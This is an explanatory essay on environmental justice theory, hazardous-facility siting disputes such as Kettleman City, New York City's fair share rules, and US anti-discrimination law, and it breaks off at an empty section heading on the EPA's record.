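In 1971, Rawls asked what rules people would agree to if they did not know their own talents or place in society. In *Reconceiving Environmental Justice* (2004), David Schlosberg argued that philosophers in this tradition had concentrated on what a fair share is and neglected why some groups keep getting worse ones. Schlosberg drew on the American philosophers Iris Marion Young and Nancy Fraser. Young argued in 1990 that insults and contempt for a group are harmful in themselves and also lead to unequal shares. Fraser first divided justice into distribution and recognition, and later added participation.

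For Fraser, people are denied recognition when institutions injure their status by treating them as less than full members of society. Axel Honneth and Charles Taylor instead treat recognition as a psychological need, so denying it injures a person's sense of worth. Fraser's version is easier to apply to a siting dispute, because one can examine the rules of a hearing without finding out how humiliated anyone felt.

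Hunold and Young (1998) also discuss a siting dispute in *Justice, Democracy, and Hazardous Siting*. In December 1981 a Massachusetts committee declared a site in the rural town of West Warren suitable for a hazardous waste plant. Residents of more than twenty communities organised against it, asking why they should bear the risk while the rest of the state suffered almost nothing. The company gave up after two years. The residents' question was about distribution, but Hunold and Young drew a conclusion about procedure. They argued that it is unjust to impose a risk on citizens who have had no part in the decision, unless there is a strong reason to do so.

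Activists were making all three kinds of demand before scholars classified them. The 1991 summit's 17 principles, set out in the United Church of Christ's *Principles of Environmental Justice* (1991), do not use the three labels, but the demands fit them easily. Full compensation for victims is a distributive demand. Ending the production of all toxins and hazardous wastes is a more radical one, because it would leave no such hazards to distribute. The right to take part "as equal partners at every level of decision-making" is procedural. The demands for self-determination, respect for treaties with Native peoples and the "cultural integrity" of communities concern recognition.

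Schlosberg later added capabilities, as the research site EnvJustice (2013) notes. The idea comes from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge a society by what its people are actually able to do and be. If two towns have the same pollutant in their wells but only one can afford another water supply, the people in the other town have lost much more.

### Kettleman City

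Kettleman City is a farmworker town in California's Central Valley, about three and a half miles from the largest hazardous waste landfill in the western United States. According to Arata (2016), in *Making Public Participation Meaningful*, the town had 1,648 residents in 2014, of whom 99.5 per cent were Hispanic and 42 per cent were immigrants. It has no council, so Kings County makes its planning decisions. Chemical Waste Management began taking hazardous waste at the landfill in 1979, but many residents did not know what was there until the late 1980s.

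In 1988 the company proposed adding an incinerator that could burn hundreds of millions of pounds of toxic waste a year. California law required the county to report on the incinerator's environmental effects and consider public comments, which it did in English. The campaign group Greenaction (2021) says that the county refused to translate permit documents or hearings and that Spanish speakers had to go to the back of the room. The county's supervisors approved the incinerator in January 1991, and residents sued.

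Judge Jeffrey Gunther of the California Superior Court set the approval aside that December in *El Pueblo Para el Aire y Agua Limpio v. County of Kings* (1991). Almost 40 per cent of the town's residents spoke only Spanish, and Gunther found that the lack of translation had "effectively precluded" their meaningful involvement. He wrote that the law would have justified translating a long summary of the report, the meeting notices and the testimony.

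Gunther's main reason, however, was that the analysis was wrong. Air pollution in the valley already exceeded legal limits. The report treated the incinerator's emissions as insignificant because the company planned to buy pollution credits from an oil refinery, but the incinerator would still have released those emissions. The report also called them trivial because they were about 0.25 per cent of the regional total. Gunther rejected that reasoning because added pollution matters more where existing pollution is worse.

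The procedural failure is therefore the best documented, and it affected everyone. Spanish speakers could not follow the process, and English speakers had misleading information.

There was a distributive failure too, but it involved the existing landfill, since the company dropped its plan for the incinerator in 1993. The Los Angeles Times' *Decisions on toxic sites spark fury in 2 communities* (2013) reported that the director of DTSC had acknowledged that year that all three of the state's hazardous waste landfills were near largely poor and mostly Latino communities. The benefits went elsewhere. The Christian Science Monitor's *Fusing Civil, Environmental Rights* reported that the company's taxes paid for about 6 per cent of Kings County's $88 million budget in 1991, but Kettleman City has only about 1 per cent of the county's people. The residents argued in court that this money had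 biased the supervisors. Gunther disagreed, because nobody had shown that any supervisor stood to gain personally.

The evidence on recognition is more open to interpretation. Officials may have refused to translate out of thrift or habit, not contempt. But on Fraser's account, their motive does not determine whether they failed to recognise residents. The county knew that many of the people closest to the site spoke only Spanish and wanted to take part, yet it ran the process as if they did not need to understand it. One organiser, Espy Maya, told the Monitor that neighbours would say, "We're Mexican people. They're not going to listen to us."

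### Would a fair procedure have been enough?

Hunold and Young expected inclusive procedures to produce the most just outcomes in most cases. This is plausible, because people who will live beside a facility have good reason to ask about alternatives and check the figures. An accurate report in Spanish would have given residents better arguments against the incinerator, but not a vote on it. The supervisors answered to the whole county, which would collect the taxes, and nearly all of its people lived elsewhere. Gunther told the county to reconsider but left it free to reach the same decision.

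Later events support this doubt. The county approved an expansion of the landfill in 2009, and the state issued the final permit in 2014. Residents' groups then filed a civil rights complaint with the EPA, which led to a settlement with the state in 2016. The Center for Public Integrity's *The decades long fight in a community treated as a dumping ground* reports that DTSC adopted new civil rights and language policies in 2022, and that officials now meet with campaigners. Greenaction's director, Bradley Angel, said that campaigners had "a seat at the table" but that decisions mostly stayed the same. The landfill still operates on a permit that was due to expire in 2013. In April 2026, DTSC expected to make its final decision on the renewal that September (DTSC 2026).

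A new state rule, still in draft in January 2026, has the same limitation. It would require translations when a facility communicates with the public, but officials could refuse a permit only on the basis of the facility's own pollution, according to CalMatters (2026). Applicants would have to study the area within one mile of the facility, and Kettleman City is three miles away, according to the local radio station KVPR (2026).

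Participation won residents clean drinking water. They had learned in 2010 that their supply contained arsenic and benzene, and the 2016 settlement replaced it with water from an aqueduct that already ran past the town. But residents negotiated that settlement with the backing of a legal complaint, which gave them more power than a hearing does. Translation alone would probably have left them better informed without changing the outcome. A fair procedure can correct an unfair result if it gives the people affected some power to change it.

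### When the dimensions come apart

Suppose ten towns need one incinerator between them, and all ten have suitable land. They could hold a lottery. One town would get the whole burden, but it could hardly call the result unfair if it had agreed to the draw. Rawls distinguished cases like this, in which a fair procedure makes the result fair, from cases like a criminal trial, in which even a well-run procedure can reach the wrong answer. Most real siting decisions are more like a trial, because the right answer depends on which places are safe and which already have more than their share of hazards.

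If the ten towns voted instead, nine could choose the tenth as the site, and could do so again for the next facility. Everyone would have an equal vote, the relevant documents and time to speak, but the same town would lose each time. That town could reasonably object to both the result and the voting rule, because a majority that never hosts a facility has little reason to look for alternatives.

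If the state orders each of ten towns to take a small incinerator and consults nobody, the burden is equal, but the towns have lost the chance to ask whether anyone needs ten incinerators. The shares may not be equal in practice either. Parsons and colleagues discuss a toxic dump placed at the same distance from an Indigenous community and a white one. This would count as fair if only distribution mattered, but the dump may do much more damage to a community that gathers its food from the land nearby. An emergency might justify acting without consultation, but siting a facility is rarely an emergency, and the state could still consult people afterwards about what should replace the facilities.

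The hardest case is a community that agrees to host a facility in return for compensation. If the company had offered Kettleman City clean water in return for the incinerator in 2010, and residents had voted to accept after receiving every document in Spanish, they would have given informed consent and received something valuable. But most Californians do not have to live near an incinerator to get safe water. The delegates of 1991 made a similar point about work when they said that nobody should have to choose between an unsafe livelihood and unemployment. On the other hand, forbidding the deal would have left residents without clean water on the ground that outsiders knew better. The best answer is probably to provide the water first and then make the offer, because a town's agreement is better evidence of fairness when the town does not need the deal to get safe water. Even then, its vote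 would not bind the next town downwind. The rule of prior informed consent for waste sent abroad raises a similar difficulty, because a government consents on behalf of the people who will live beside the dump.

### Indigenous objections

All of these cases treat land, risk and money as things that people can divide, and some Indigenous scholars object to this. Dina Gilio-Whitaker, a Colville scholar, criticises distributive justice for treating land as a commodity, which conflicts with how many Indigenous peoples understand it. Whyte (2016), in *Indigenous Experience, Environmental Justice and Settler Colonialism*, accepts that the distribution of pollution matters but argues that focusing on it misses another injustice. A people may understand itself through its responsibilities to particular places, animals and plants. When a settler society destroys those places, it takes away the people's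 means of continuing as a people.

The pollution of the Tarawera River in New Zealand shows the difference. Kawerau, a town where 62 per cent of people identified as Māori in 2018, grew up around the country's largest paper mill, which discharged its waste into the river. According to Parsons and colleagues, the local tribe, Ngāti Rangitihi, reported that its members could no longer gather fish, watercress and birds there, or swim safely. An official who considered only how pollution is distributed could compare the pollution with that in wealthier towns and pay compensation. The money would replace the food, but it would not restore the gathering, or what older people taught children by the river.

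Recognition seems to answer this objection, but the Dene political theorist Glen Coulthard doubts that recognition by the state does. Canadian governments have acknowledged Indigenous cultures and signed agreements, yet Canadian courts still let the state decide on dams, mines and forestry on Indigenous land, subject to certain duties. In the United States, tribes are governments, so inviting their members to a public hearing is a poor substitute for negotiating with the tribes themselves. For this reason, Skinner-Thompson argues in *Tribal Air* that fair shares and fair hearings do not fully account for tribal sovereignty.

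In a 2011 paper, Whyte listed three difficulties with taking sovereignty seriously: tribes' situations differ greatly, people disagree about what counts as traditional, and tribal governments sometimes make decisions that environmental justice activists dislike. If a tribal government agrees to host a waste site, the delegates' principle of self-determination supports its right to do so, but their demand to end the production of toxic waste counts against the site. The 1991 text contains no rule for choosing between them.

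### Is recognition a separate requirement?

Schlosberg treats recognition as a third requirement of justice. Others think it matters only because its absence causes unfair shares and unfair procedures. The philosopher David Miller argues that equal respect is already built into both, because nobody can design fair shares or a fair hearing for people without first counting them as equals. The political theorist Andrew Dobson goes further, claiming that all justice is distributive. The best argument on this side is that if Kettleman City had received accurate documents in Spanish, equal speaking time, real power over the decision and no more than its share of waste, it would be hard to say what injustice remained. If recognition adds nothing once the other requirements are met, it may not be a separate requirement.

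Schlosberg replies that people will never get those fair shares without respect. Kettleman City is good evidence for this. Eighteen years after Judge Gunther's ruling corrected the county's procedure, the county held hearings on the landfill expansion. According to the 2015 complaint, it again refused to translate key documents and gave Spanish speakers less time to talk. But Schlosberg's reply shows only that disrespect causes the other failures, which Miller could accept.

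Schlosberg also has a better argument, taken from Young, that respect is a relationship between people and cannot be handed out like housing or money. Suppose the county had given Spanish speakers interpreters and equal time and had turned down the incinerator, but had made them sit at the back. They would have had a fair share and a real hearing but still been wronged. Miller could answer that a hearing with segregated seats was never fair, which would make the dispute mostly about what counts as "procedure".

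That answer does not work for the Tarawera River. The loss there is not about seats or speaking time, and a larger share of some other good would not make up for it. The case for treating recognition as a separate requirement is strongest when, as here, a people loses a way of life and the rest of society does not count it as a loss. In an ordinary landfill dispute, recognition is more useful for explaining why the same town keeps losing.

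## Fair share rules for unwanted facilities

Residents of towns that keep receiving unwanted facilities often ask for a fair share rule, under which each community should host no more than its proportionate part of the facilities that everyone needs. Jury service works similarly, because people serve when their turn comes, whatever they would pay to avoid it. The principle is harder to apply to facilities because people disagree about what the shares should be proportional to.

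In *What's Fairness Got to Do with It?*, Been (1993) examined the ideas of fairness behind American proposals for siting reform and found that they would lead to very different programmes.

### What a fair share could mean

The simplest rule is equal distribution. If a city must shelter 10,000 homeless people and has 100 neighbourhoods with suitable land, each neighbourhood takes 100 people. Some facilities, such as a plant for treating sewage sludge, work best as one large site. For such a facility, the neighbourhoods could draw lots, which would give each the same chance of hosting it.

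Progressive siting gives better-off neighbourhoods more than an equal share of unwanted facilities. One argument for it is that it makes up for past discrimination, but this argument requires evidence that officials discriminated. A stronger argument is that the same facility can do more harm in one place than in another. If two neighbourhoods each burn half of a region's medical waste, and people in one of them are already in poorer health, equal amounts of waste will cause unequal harm. The practical difficulty is that wealthy people can move away and stop paying taxes there.

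Under a compensation scheme, the facility goes wherever it works best, and the places that avoided it pay the hosts for their losses. Making those who benefit carry the cost also involves payment, but it is meant to reduce waste as well. A manufacturer that pays for all the damage its waste does will pass the cost on to its customers, who will buy less, and it will have a reason to produce less waste. Compensation from general taxes could be just as good for the hosts, but it would not have this effect.

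Equal concern, an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, requires officials to give a harm the same weight in their decisions whoever suffers it. They could still choose a site with five poor neighbours over one with 25 rich neighbours, because fewer people would be at risk. But they could not choose a site for its cheap land if the land was cheap only because of prejudice against the people living there.

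### One station and three districts

Suppose a city with three districts needs another transfer station, where collection trucks unload their garbage for larger vehicles to haul away. The city produces 880 tons a day and its existing stations can take 600, so the new one must take 280.

| | Harbour | Suburb | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 50,000 | 200,000 | 100,000 |
| Waste produced, tons a day | 80 | 200 | 600 |
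| Existing station capacity, tons a day | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Average income | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
| People living beside the best site | 900 | 300 | 2,000 |
| Cost of building there | $20 million | $30 million | $60 million |

A "proportionate" rule could put the station in any of three districts, depending on how shares are measured. If every district should have the same capacity, each needs about 293 tons, and the station goes to Harbour, which is furthest below that. If capacity should be proportional to population, the station goes to Suburb, which needs 503 tons and has 200. If capacity should be proportional to the waste each district produces, it goes to Centre, which needs 600 tons and has 300.

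Progressive siting would also put the station in Centre, the richest district. Equal concern would favour Suburb, where the fewest people live beside the site, provided the station did the same harm to each neighbour. A compensation scheme would probably put it in Harbour, where building is cheapest, and charge the other districts. If the neighbours lost $880,000 a year and every resident of the city paid an equal share, Centre would pay about $251,000. If each district paid in proportion to its waste, Centre would pay $600,000, and its offices and restaurants would have a good reason to throw less away.

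If a council promises fair shares without choosing between these measures, the official who does the calculation will make the choice. The size of the area used to measure shares also matters. Maantay (2019) observed that the scale at which people frame a claim of injustice can distort their sense of what is fair. For example, a suburb of 200,000 people might have exactly its share of facilities, while 300 of them live with the noise and trucks.

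Building a small station in each district would leave 3,200 people living beside a station instead of 300. Even if a station a third of the size did a third of the harm to each neighbour, the total harm would be more than three times as great. Small stations also tend to cost more per ton. But concentrating facilities can increase inequity. Been cites a study of hazardous waste plants and transport routes around Albany, New York, in which choosing the cheapest plan increased inequity by 110 per cent, measured by the highest risk that any one neighbourhood faced.

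The argument that another facility matters less to a neighbourhood that already has several may hold for ugliness or stigma, but it is a poor argument about air pollution, as Judge Gunther's ruling on Kettleman City showed. A city can often keep the savings from large facilities and still share the burden by building one large station and putting the next unwanted facility, of whatever kind, in a different district.

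### New York City's criteria

The best-known fair share rule is in New York City's charter, which voters revised in 1989. The detailed criteria took effect in 1991 and cover welcome facilities, such as libraries, as well as unwelcome ones. Each year the mayor must publish a "statement of needs" that lists the facilities the city plans to open or expand. An agency that proposes a site must consider whether the facility fits its surroundings, whether a concentration of facilities would harm the neighbourhood, and whether the site is cost-effective. Stricter rules apply to shelters and other residential facilities in districts that are among the 20 with the most beds per resident and have a ratio above the city's. There the agency must also consider the combined effect of nearby facilities and whether the facility could go in a less burdened district.

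The criteria do not limit how many facilities a district may host or set weights for balancing fairness against cost. An agency can therefore consider fairness, choose the most burdened district in the city and still comply. The New York City Council complained in a 2017 report that an unfair siting took no more work than a fair one and required no extra mitigation, so it often remained the easiest option.

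If an agency ignores the criteria, its opponents can sue. In 1993 Judge Stephen Crane heard a challenge to the city's choice of two East River piers for a garage and fuelling station. Officials had argued partly that using land the city already owned was cheaper. Been quotes the ruling that accepting this argument would make the criteria "illusory", because it would decide every case. Much of the city's land was in poor neighbourhoods, where it had taken property for unpaid taxes. Campaigners also used the new rules to organise. According to Gotham Gazette, they hoped for early warning of waste projects, and New York Lawyers for the Public Interest stopped two sludge treatment plants.

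Soon after the criteria took effect, Mayor David Dinkins proposed replacing large homeless shelters with 24 smaller ones across the city. The chosen neighbourhoods protested and Dinkins backed down. A commission then recommended that the city leave shelters to private charities, partly because charities would have more freedom to choose sites. Trying to spread facilities can therefore hurt the people who need them, if the new neighbourhoods are powerful enough to keep the facilities out. The danger is greater with shelters than with landfills, because shelters serve the poorest residents directly.

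The city's planning department reviewed the criteria in 1995 and recommended changes, but nobody had revised them by 2023, when the New York City Comptroller, the city's elected financial watchdog, published the *Audit Report on New York City's Compliance with Fair Share*. The auditors looked at 230 projects from fiscal years 2018 to 2022. For 170 of them, nearly all homeless shelters, no independent body had checked the agency's fair share statement before the decision. Sixty-seven of those 170 projects were in districts that already had a high ratio of beds to residents, and only one of the 67 statements assessed the effect on the neighbourhood. One Bronx district reached 24 shelters. The agencies were still using unpublished bed ratios from 2015. The yearly statements of needs had listed only six new shelter projects, while the homeless services department had filed papers for 166.

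The auditors found that no agency was responsible for enforcing the criteria. The mayor's office began tracking the statements centrally but only partly agreed with the recommendation that one body enforce the rules. The planning department promised new bed ratios.

A companion analysis, the New York City Comptroller's *Fair Share?* (2023), found that fire stations, police precincts and childcare centres were spread fairly across the city, but homeless shelters, social services, parks and waste transfer sites were not. Some communities had 100 times as many shelter beds as others, and waste transfer sites were more likely to be in poorer areas. The analysis did not compare this distribution with the years before 1991, so it cannot show whether the distribution would have been worse without the criteria. But the findings are good evidence that disclosure did not produce fair shares, particularly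 as agencies often failed to disclose.

The dispute over whether to turn disclosure into a binding rule continued in 2025. In citymeetings.nyc's *improving the fair share process for facility siting and housing* (2025), a transcript of a hearing on further changes to the charter, Commissioner Carl Weisbrod acknowledged that fair share had not met the expectations of 1989. Howard Slatkin, a witness, warned against relying only on formulas. Another witness, Jessica Katz, worried that a binding rule could be used to keep out supportive housing and so discriminate against its residents. This is a serious objection to limits on shelters and homes, which also restrict where vulnerable people can live, but it does not apply to limits on garbage.

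The council had already amended the section on the statement of needs in December 2024, effective April 2025, according to American Legal Publishing's online copy of the charter. In November 2025 voters approved a faster route for affordable housing in the 12 districts that build the least of it. Unlike the 1991 criteria, the faster route has a consequence for districts that do less than their share.

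### The waste equity law

The criteria apply only to the city's own facilities, which made up 7,040 of the 32,437 in its database in 2022, so they did not cover the private waste transfer stations concentrated in a few neighbourhoods. The New York City Council addressed these stations with *Local Law 152* (2018), known as the waste equity law. The law requires officials to reduce the amount of waste the stations may accept, by 50 per cent in one district of northern Brooklyn and by 33 per cent in two districts of the Bronx and one in Queens, according to the city sanitation department's *Report on the Implementation of New York City's Waste Equity Law* (2020).

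The council passed the law by 32 votes to 13, and the cuts take effect as each station renews its permit (Szczepanski, 2019, *Court Dismisses Industry Challenge to NYC Waste Equity Law*). The waste industry sued, but by the time an appeal court upheld the law, the city had cut more than 10,000 tons of permitted daily capacity, most of it in northern Brooklyn, Waste Dive reported.

This law is much stronger than the criteria because it names the districts and sets the numbers, so an agency can't consider the matter and then do nothing. But it limits permitted capacity, which can be far more than a station uses. A station that has a permit for 1,000 tons a day and handles 400 could lose half its permitted capacity and still take in the same amount. The law also doesn't decide which other places should take the waste. To find out whether it has shared the burden more fairly, one would need to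 compare the tons each district handled before and after the cuts.

### Paying communities to accept a facility

Economists and legal scholars have often preferred compensating host communities to applying fair share formulas. With compensation, the facility can go to the safest or cheapest site, and nobody has to calculate each district's share. In one case that Been mentions, a landfill company offered every resident of Lewiston, New York, $960 a year for 20 years in return for permission to expand.

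Deciding who should be compensated is difficult. Tenants live with the smell, but landlords may lose rent, and future residents cannot negotiate. In Kings County, the landfill's taxes went to a government whose voters mostly lived far from Kettleman City. Setting the price is also difficult, because a small town that knows less than the company about the risks may ask for too little. Full compensation can also be wasteful. If a neighbour could avoid $100,000 of damage by spending $1,000 on precautions, a promise to pay for all the damage removes the reason to take them.

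In a reverse auction, an agency offers a sum to any community with a suitable site and keeps raising it until one accepts. This finds a willing host cheaply, and supporters can fairly say that nobody is forced to take part. But a poor town will usually accept before a rich one because it needs the money more. Bullard objected to paying people to "accept risks that others can afford to escape". Society lets people take dangerous jobs for higher pay, so the objection cannot be to all payment for accepting risk. It is strongest where a town would refuse the facility if it already had decent schools or clean water.

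Been describes an auction that would remove the advantage of wealth by giving rich and poor communities the same number of veto chips. Suppose five communities must share 15 facilities, from a home for young offenders to a radioactive waste dump. Each community gets ten chips and can spend them to avoid the facilities it dislikes most. If it spends four to avoid the dump, it has six left for everything else. When nobody else wants to bid on a facility, a lottery assigns it to one of the communities still in the draw. However, the city would have to know years in advance which facilities it would need, and every community would need equally good information about them.

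Offering money can also make people less willing to accept a facility. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village, about a proposed nuclear waste repository. About half said they would accept it. When the researchers added an offer of yearly compensation, support fell to about a quarter. One explanation is that people who were ready to accept it as a civic duty did not want to sell their consent. The survey counts against the assumption that a large enough offer will always work, though it covered only one project and does not show that payments usually reduce support.

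### Consent and nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and governments generally plan to bury it deep underground. Because one or two sites can serve a whole country, the burden can't be divided equally. Finland, Canada and the United States have tried asking communities for consent, with different results.

Finnish law has let the host municipality veto a nuclear waste repository since 1987. Posiva, a company owned by the country's nuclear power firms, studied four sites, and in January 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept the project. Parliament approved it the next year. Posiva has since dug the tunnels, applied for an operating licence in 2021 and begun trials without radioactive fuel in 2024. Eurajoki already had nuclear reactors, which produced much of the waste and brought the municipality jobs and taxes. It is unusual for a host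 community to have benefited in this way from the source of the risk it accepts.

When hosts must consent to a facility, whoever decides which communities count as hosts has a great deal of power. In 2010 Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the country's nuclear companies fund, invited communities to volunteer for a waste site, and 22 came forward. In November 2024 it chose a site in north-western Ontario, after the council of Ignace, a township of about 1,200 people, had declared itself willing and members of the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had voted to let detailed studies go ahead. Ignace's agreement is worth about C$170 million over 80 years, although the township is about 40 km from the site. Eagle Lake First Nation, which is also nearby, went to court the following month because the organisation had not treated it as a host.

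In 1987, Congress decided to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no commercial nuclear power, as a permanent repository for spent nuclear fuel. Congress overruled Nevada's formal objection in 2002, but the state kept fighting, and the Obama administration stopped the project in 2010. Congress had also created an office to find a volunteer site. It offered grants to communities willing to consider storing the fuel, and most applicants were Native American tribes. The office closed in 1995 without finding a site. A federal commission recommended a consent-based process in 2012, and in 2023 the Department of Energy gave $26 million to groups working on how to run one, but the country still has no permanent repository for its commercial fuel. A repository for waste from nuclear weapons work opened in New Mexico in 1999 with strong support from the nearby town of Carlsbad.

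Three countries are too few to prove that a veto speeds things up, and Finland's success probably owes a lot to Eurajoki's long experience with reactors. But the American record shows that overruling a host can take longer than persuading one. It also supports Bullard's worry about payment, since a nationwide offer mainly attracted some of the country's poorest communities.

### Cutting the waste instead

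Many activists reject the choice between these schemes because each takes the amount of waste as given. The campaigner Deeohn Ferris described the movement's aim as "equal protection, not equal pollution". On this view, moving a landfill from a Black neighbourhood to a white one only changes who suffers, and communities should oppose new sites everywhere until industry finds it cheaper to stop making the waste. Luke Cole, a lawyer for the movement, argued that local opposition had already pushed companies from controlling pollution towards preventing it.

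The economic reasoning behind fair share rules is sound. When companies can dump waste cheaply where residents cannot resist, they pay too little for disposal and produce too much waste. Spreading sites evenly would correct this only slightly, because most consumers would still live far from any landfill. Charging companies for the full damage their waste causes would work better.

Prevention cannot deal with waste that already exists, however. Once trucks had sprayed PCBs onto Warren County's soil, it was too late to reduce them at source, and the same is true of fuel already used in reactors. Blocking every new site also leaves the old ones in use. When new landfills are hard to open, companies have more reason to expand existing ones, as happened near Kettleman City, so a campaign that succeeds everywhere else can add to the burden there. Some states now refuse certain permits in heavily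 burdened areas, which limits such expansions.

Higher charges on waste can also hurt the poor most, because they spend more of their income on goods. Some workers may lose their jobs if factories move to places without the charge. Governments can return the money they collect to poorer households, but they have more trouble stopping companies from sending waste to places that charge less.

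## Discriminatory intent and disparate impact in US law

When residents challenge the siting of a hazardous facility in a US court, the result usually depends on whether the court applies an intent test or a disparate impact test. Under an intent test, they must show that officials chose the site at least partly because of race. Under a disparate impact test, they must show that a neutral rule or decision disproportionately harms a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Residents can often begin to show disparate impact with census figures and a map, but almost none have proved intent.

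A discrimination claim under the US Constitution requires proof of intent. For decades, federal regulations under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 held anyone who took federal money, including the state agencies that issue pollution permits, to a disparate impact test, which does not require that proof. Since December 2025, federal departments have been removing the test from their regulations.

### What counts as intent

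The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deny anyone "the equal protection of the laws". In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force of Washington, D.C., challenged a written test that they failed about four times as often as white applicants. The Supreme Court upheld the test. Justice Byron White wrote that a law is not unconstitutional merely because it affects one race more than another. He feared that a different rule would threaten many tax, welfare and licensing laws that burden the poor more than the rich.

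A year later, in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corporation* (1977), the Court listed the kinds of evidence that judges should consider to decide whether officials intended to discriminate when nobody admits to it. Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago where 27 of 64,000 residents were Black, had refused to rezone land for 190 low- and moderate-income homes.

| Kind of evidence | What it might look like in a siting dispute |
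|---|---|
| Effect of the decision | The site's neighbours are mostly Black in a mostly white county |
| Historical background | The same council put its earlier dumps in Black districts |
| Sequence of events | The council rezoned the land for industry soon after Black families moved in |
| Departure from normal procedure | The council skipped a hearing that it usually holds |
| Departure from normal standards | The site fails a test that ruled out other sites |
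| Statements and records | Minutes or letters mention the race of the neighbours |

Race need not be the only or main reason for a decision, as long as it was a motivating factor. If residents prove that it was, officials can still win by showing that they would have made the same choice anyway. A decision's effect alone is rarely enough to prove intent. The Court's example of an exception was an Alabama law that redrew Tuskegee into a 28-sided shape and removed nearly all of its Black voters. Arlington Heights won because it had long reserved the area for single-family houses and had followed its usual procedure.

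Officials do not violate the Equal Protection Clause merely by knowing that a decision will harm one group more than others. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned job preferences for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men, the Supreme Court held that a decision is intentionally discriminatory only if officials made it at least partly "because of" the harm to the group, not merely "in spite of" it. A county can therefore choose a landfill site for its cheap land without violating the clause, even if it expects the landfill to burden Black residents more than others.

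### Three landfills

*Bean v. Southwestern Waste Management* (1979), the Houston case for which Bullard mapped the city's dumps, was one of the first to apply these rules to waste. The residents asked Judge Gabrielle McDonald to stop the landfill before trial. McDonald accepted that the landfill would do them irreparable harm and thought it made no sense to put it so close to homes and to a high school without air conditioning. But the residents also had to show that they would probably prove intent, and the figures before the court did not support their case. Of 17 sites operating under state health department permits in 1978, ten had opened in census tracts where at most a quarter of residents were minorities, and only three in tracts where more than half were.

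Those figures differ greatly from Bullard's, partly because they cover a different set of sites and use tracts instead of neighbourhoods. The outcome of a lawsuit can therefore depend on the technical question of who counts as a neighbour. McDonald refused the injunction, the landfill opened, and the residents lost at trial several years later.

In *East Bibb Twiggs Neighborhood Association v. Macon-Bibb County Planning and Zoning Commission* (1989), a Georgia commission refused a private landfill, citing nearby homes and truck traffic, then reheard the application and approved it. About 60 per cent of people in the census tract were Black. Under *Arlington Heights*, judges are supposed to examine reversals like this, but the judge found no sign that race had changed anyone's vote. The only other private landfill the commission had approved was in a tract that was about three-quarters white.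 The residents had to prove a pattern, and two landfills were too few to show one.

The Virginia case of *R.I.S.E. v. Kay* (1991) involved a much clearer pattern. About half of the people in King and Queen County were Black, but the neighbours of its three existing landfills were almost all Black. The county wanted to put a fourth near a church founded by freed slaves, where 64 per cent of the people within half a mile were Black. It had also gone to court to stop a private landfill in a mostly white area. Judge Richard Williams found that the county's landfills had disproportionately affected Black residents, but he ruled for the county because the private site had posed serious environmental problems, officials had reason to think the new site suitable, and they had considered alternatives that residents suggested. Williams wrote that the Constitution does not oblige officials to equalise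 the effects of their decisions.

The residents in *R.I.S.E.* had evidence of disparate impact and of history, and what looked like a double standard, but no evidence that the officials' stated reasons were false. A county can usually offer such reasons, since land is nearly always cheaper, flatter or easier to buy in one place than another.

One intent case from Louisiana has gone further. In 2023 residents and a church sued St. James Parish (the state's term for a county), alleging that the parish had put 20 of its 24 industrial plants in two majority-Black districts and that its 2014 land-use plan gave buffer zones to Catholic churches and tourist plantations but not to Black churches. The trial judge dismissed most of the claims because the plaintiffs had sued too long after the plan's adoption. In April 2025 a federal appeals court revived the case, treating the plan as one part of a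 longer pattern. A written plan with different rules for different districts is better evidence of intent than the location of a single landfill, but the plaintiffs still had to prove their allegations when the case went back to the trial court.

### Rules against discriminatory effects

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. It requires each department to write rules to "effectuate" that ban. The first model rules came out in December 1964, five months after the act, and forbade recipients to use methods that had the "effect" of discriminating. Other departments copied them. In 1973 the Justice Department added a clause that barred recipients from choosing a facility's location with the "purpose or effect" of discriminating. EPA's rules have a similar clause.

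These rules applied to most waste and pollution permits because state environmental agencies take EPA grants. They did not bind a waste company that took no federal money, and they did not cover discrimination based on income, so a poor white town had no claim under them.

An unequal effect alone does not violate a disparate-impact rule. As the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program describes the usual test, complainants must first show, generally with extensive statistics, that a particular policy caused significant harm to a protected group. If the policy has a legitimate goal, they must also show that another policy would achieve it with less discrimination.

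Warren County shows how hard the last step can be. The disparity was easy to show, but Chatham County had withdrawn its site, and the area around the Alabama landfill had an even higher Black share of the population. The residents would probably have had to argue for treating or burning the soil, and the state would have replied that this cost too much. In *R.I.S.E.*, by contrast, the judge had already found a disproportionate effect, so an impact test would have turned the case into a dispute about other sites.

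### Sandoval and South Camden

For years it was unclear whether residents could sue to enforce the effects rules. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that private parties could not. The plaintiff, a Spanish speaker, had challenged Alabama's decision to give its driving test only in English. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned for the majority that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, so the right to sue under the statute did not extend to rules forbidding conduct that the statute allowed. The majority assumed without deciding that the rules were valid.

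Five days before that decision, residents of Camden, New Jersey, had won a disparate impact case. A cement company had built a plant in the city's Waterfront South neighbourhood to grind slag, a waste from steel furnaces, and the plant would bring tens of thousands of truck trips a year. About 91 per cent of the neighbourhood's residents were people of colour, and the area already had a sewage works, a garbage incinerator and two Superfund sites. In *South Camden Citizens in Action v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection*, Judge Stephen Orlofsky blocked the plant on 19 April 2001. The state had checked that the plant met air quality standards but not whether its combined effects would fall unequally by race, and Orlofsky held that EPA's rules required it to check that too.

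After *Sandoval*, Orlofsky kept the order in force by allowing the residents to use another civil rights law, but an appeals court overturned that ruling in December 2001 and the plant opened. The residents' separate claim of intentional discrimination failed in 2006, although the plant, the neighbourhood and the evidence of harm were the same as when they won the injunction under the impact test.

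### The Environmental Protection Agency's record

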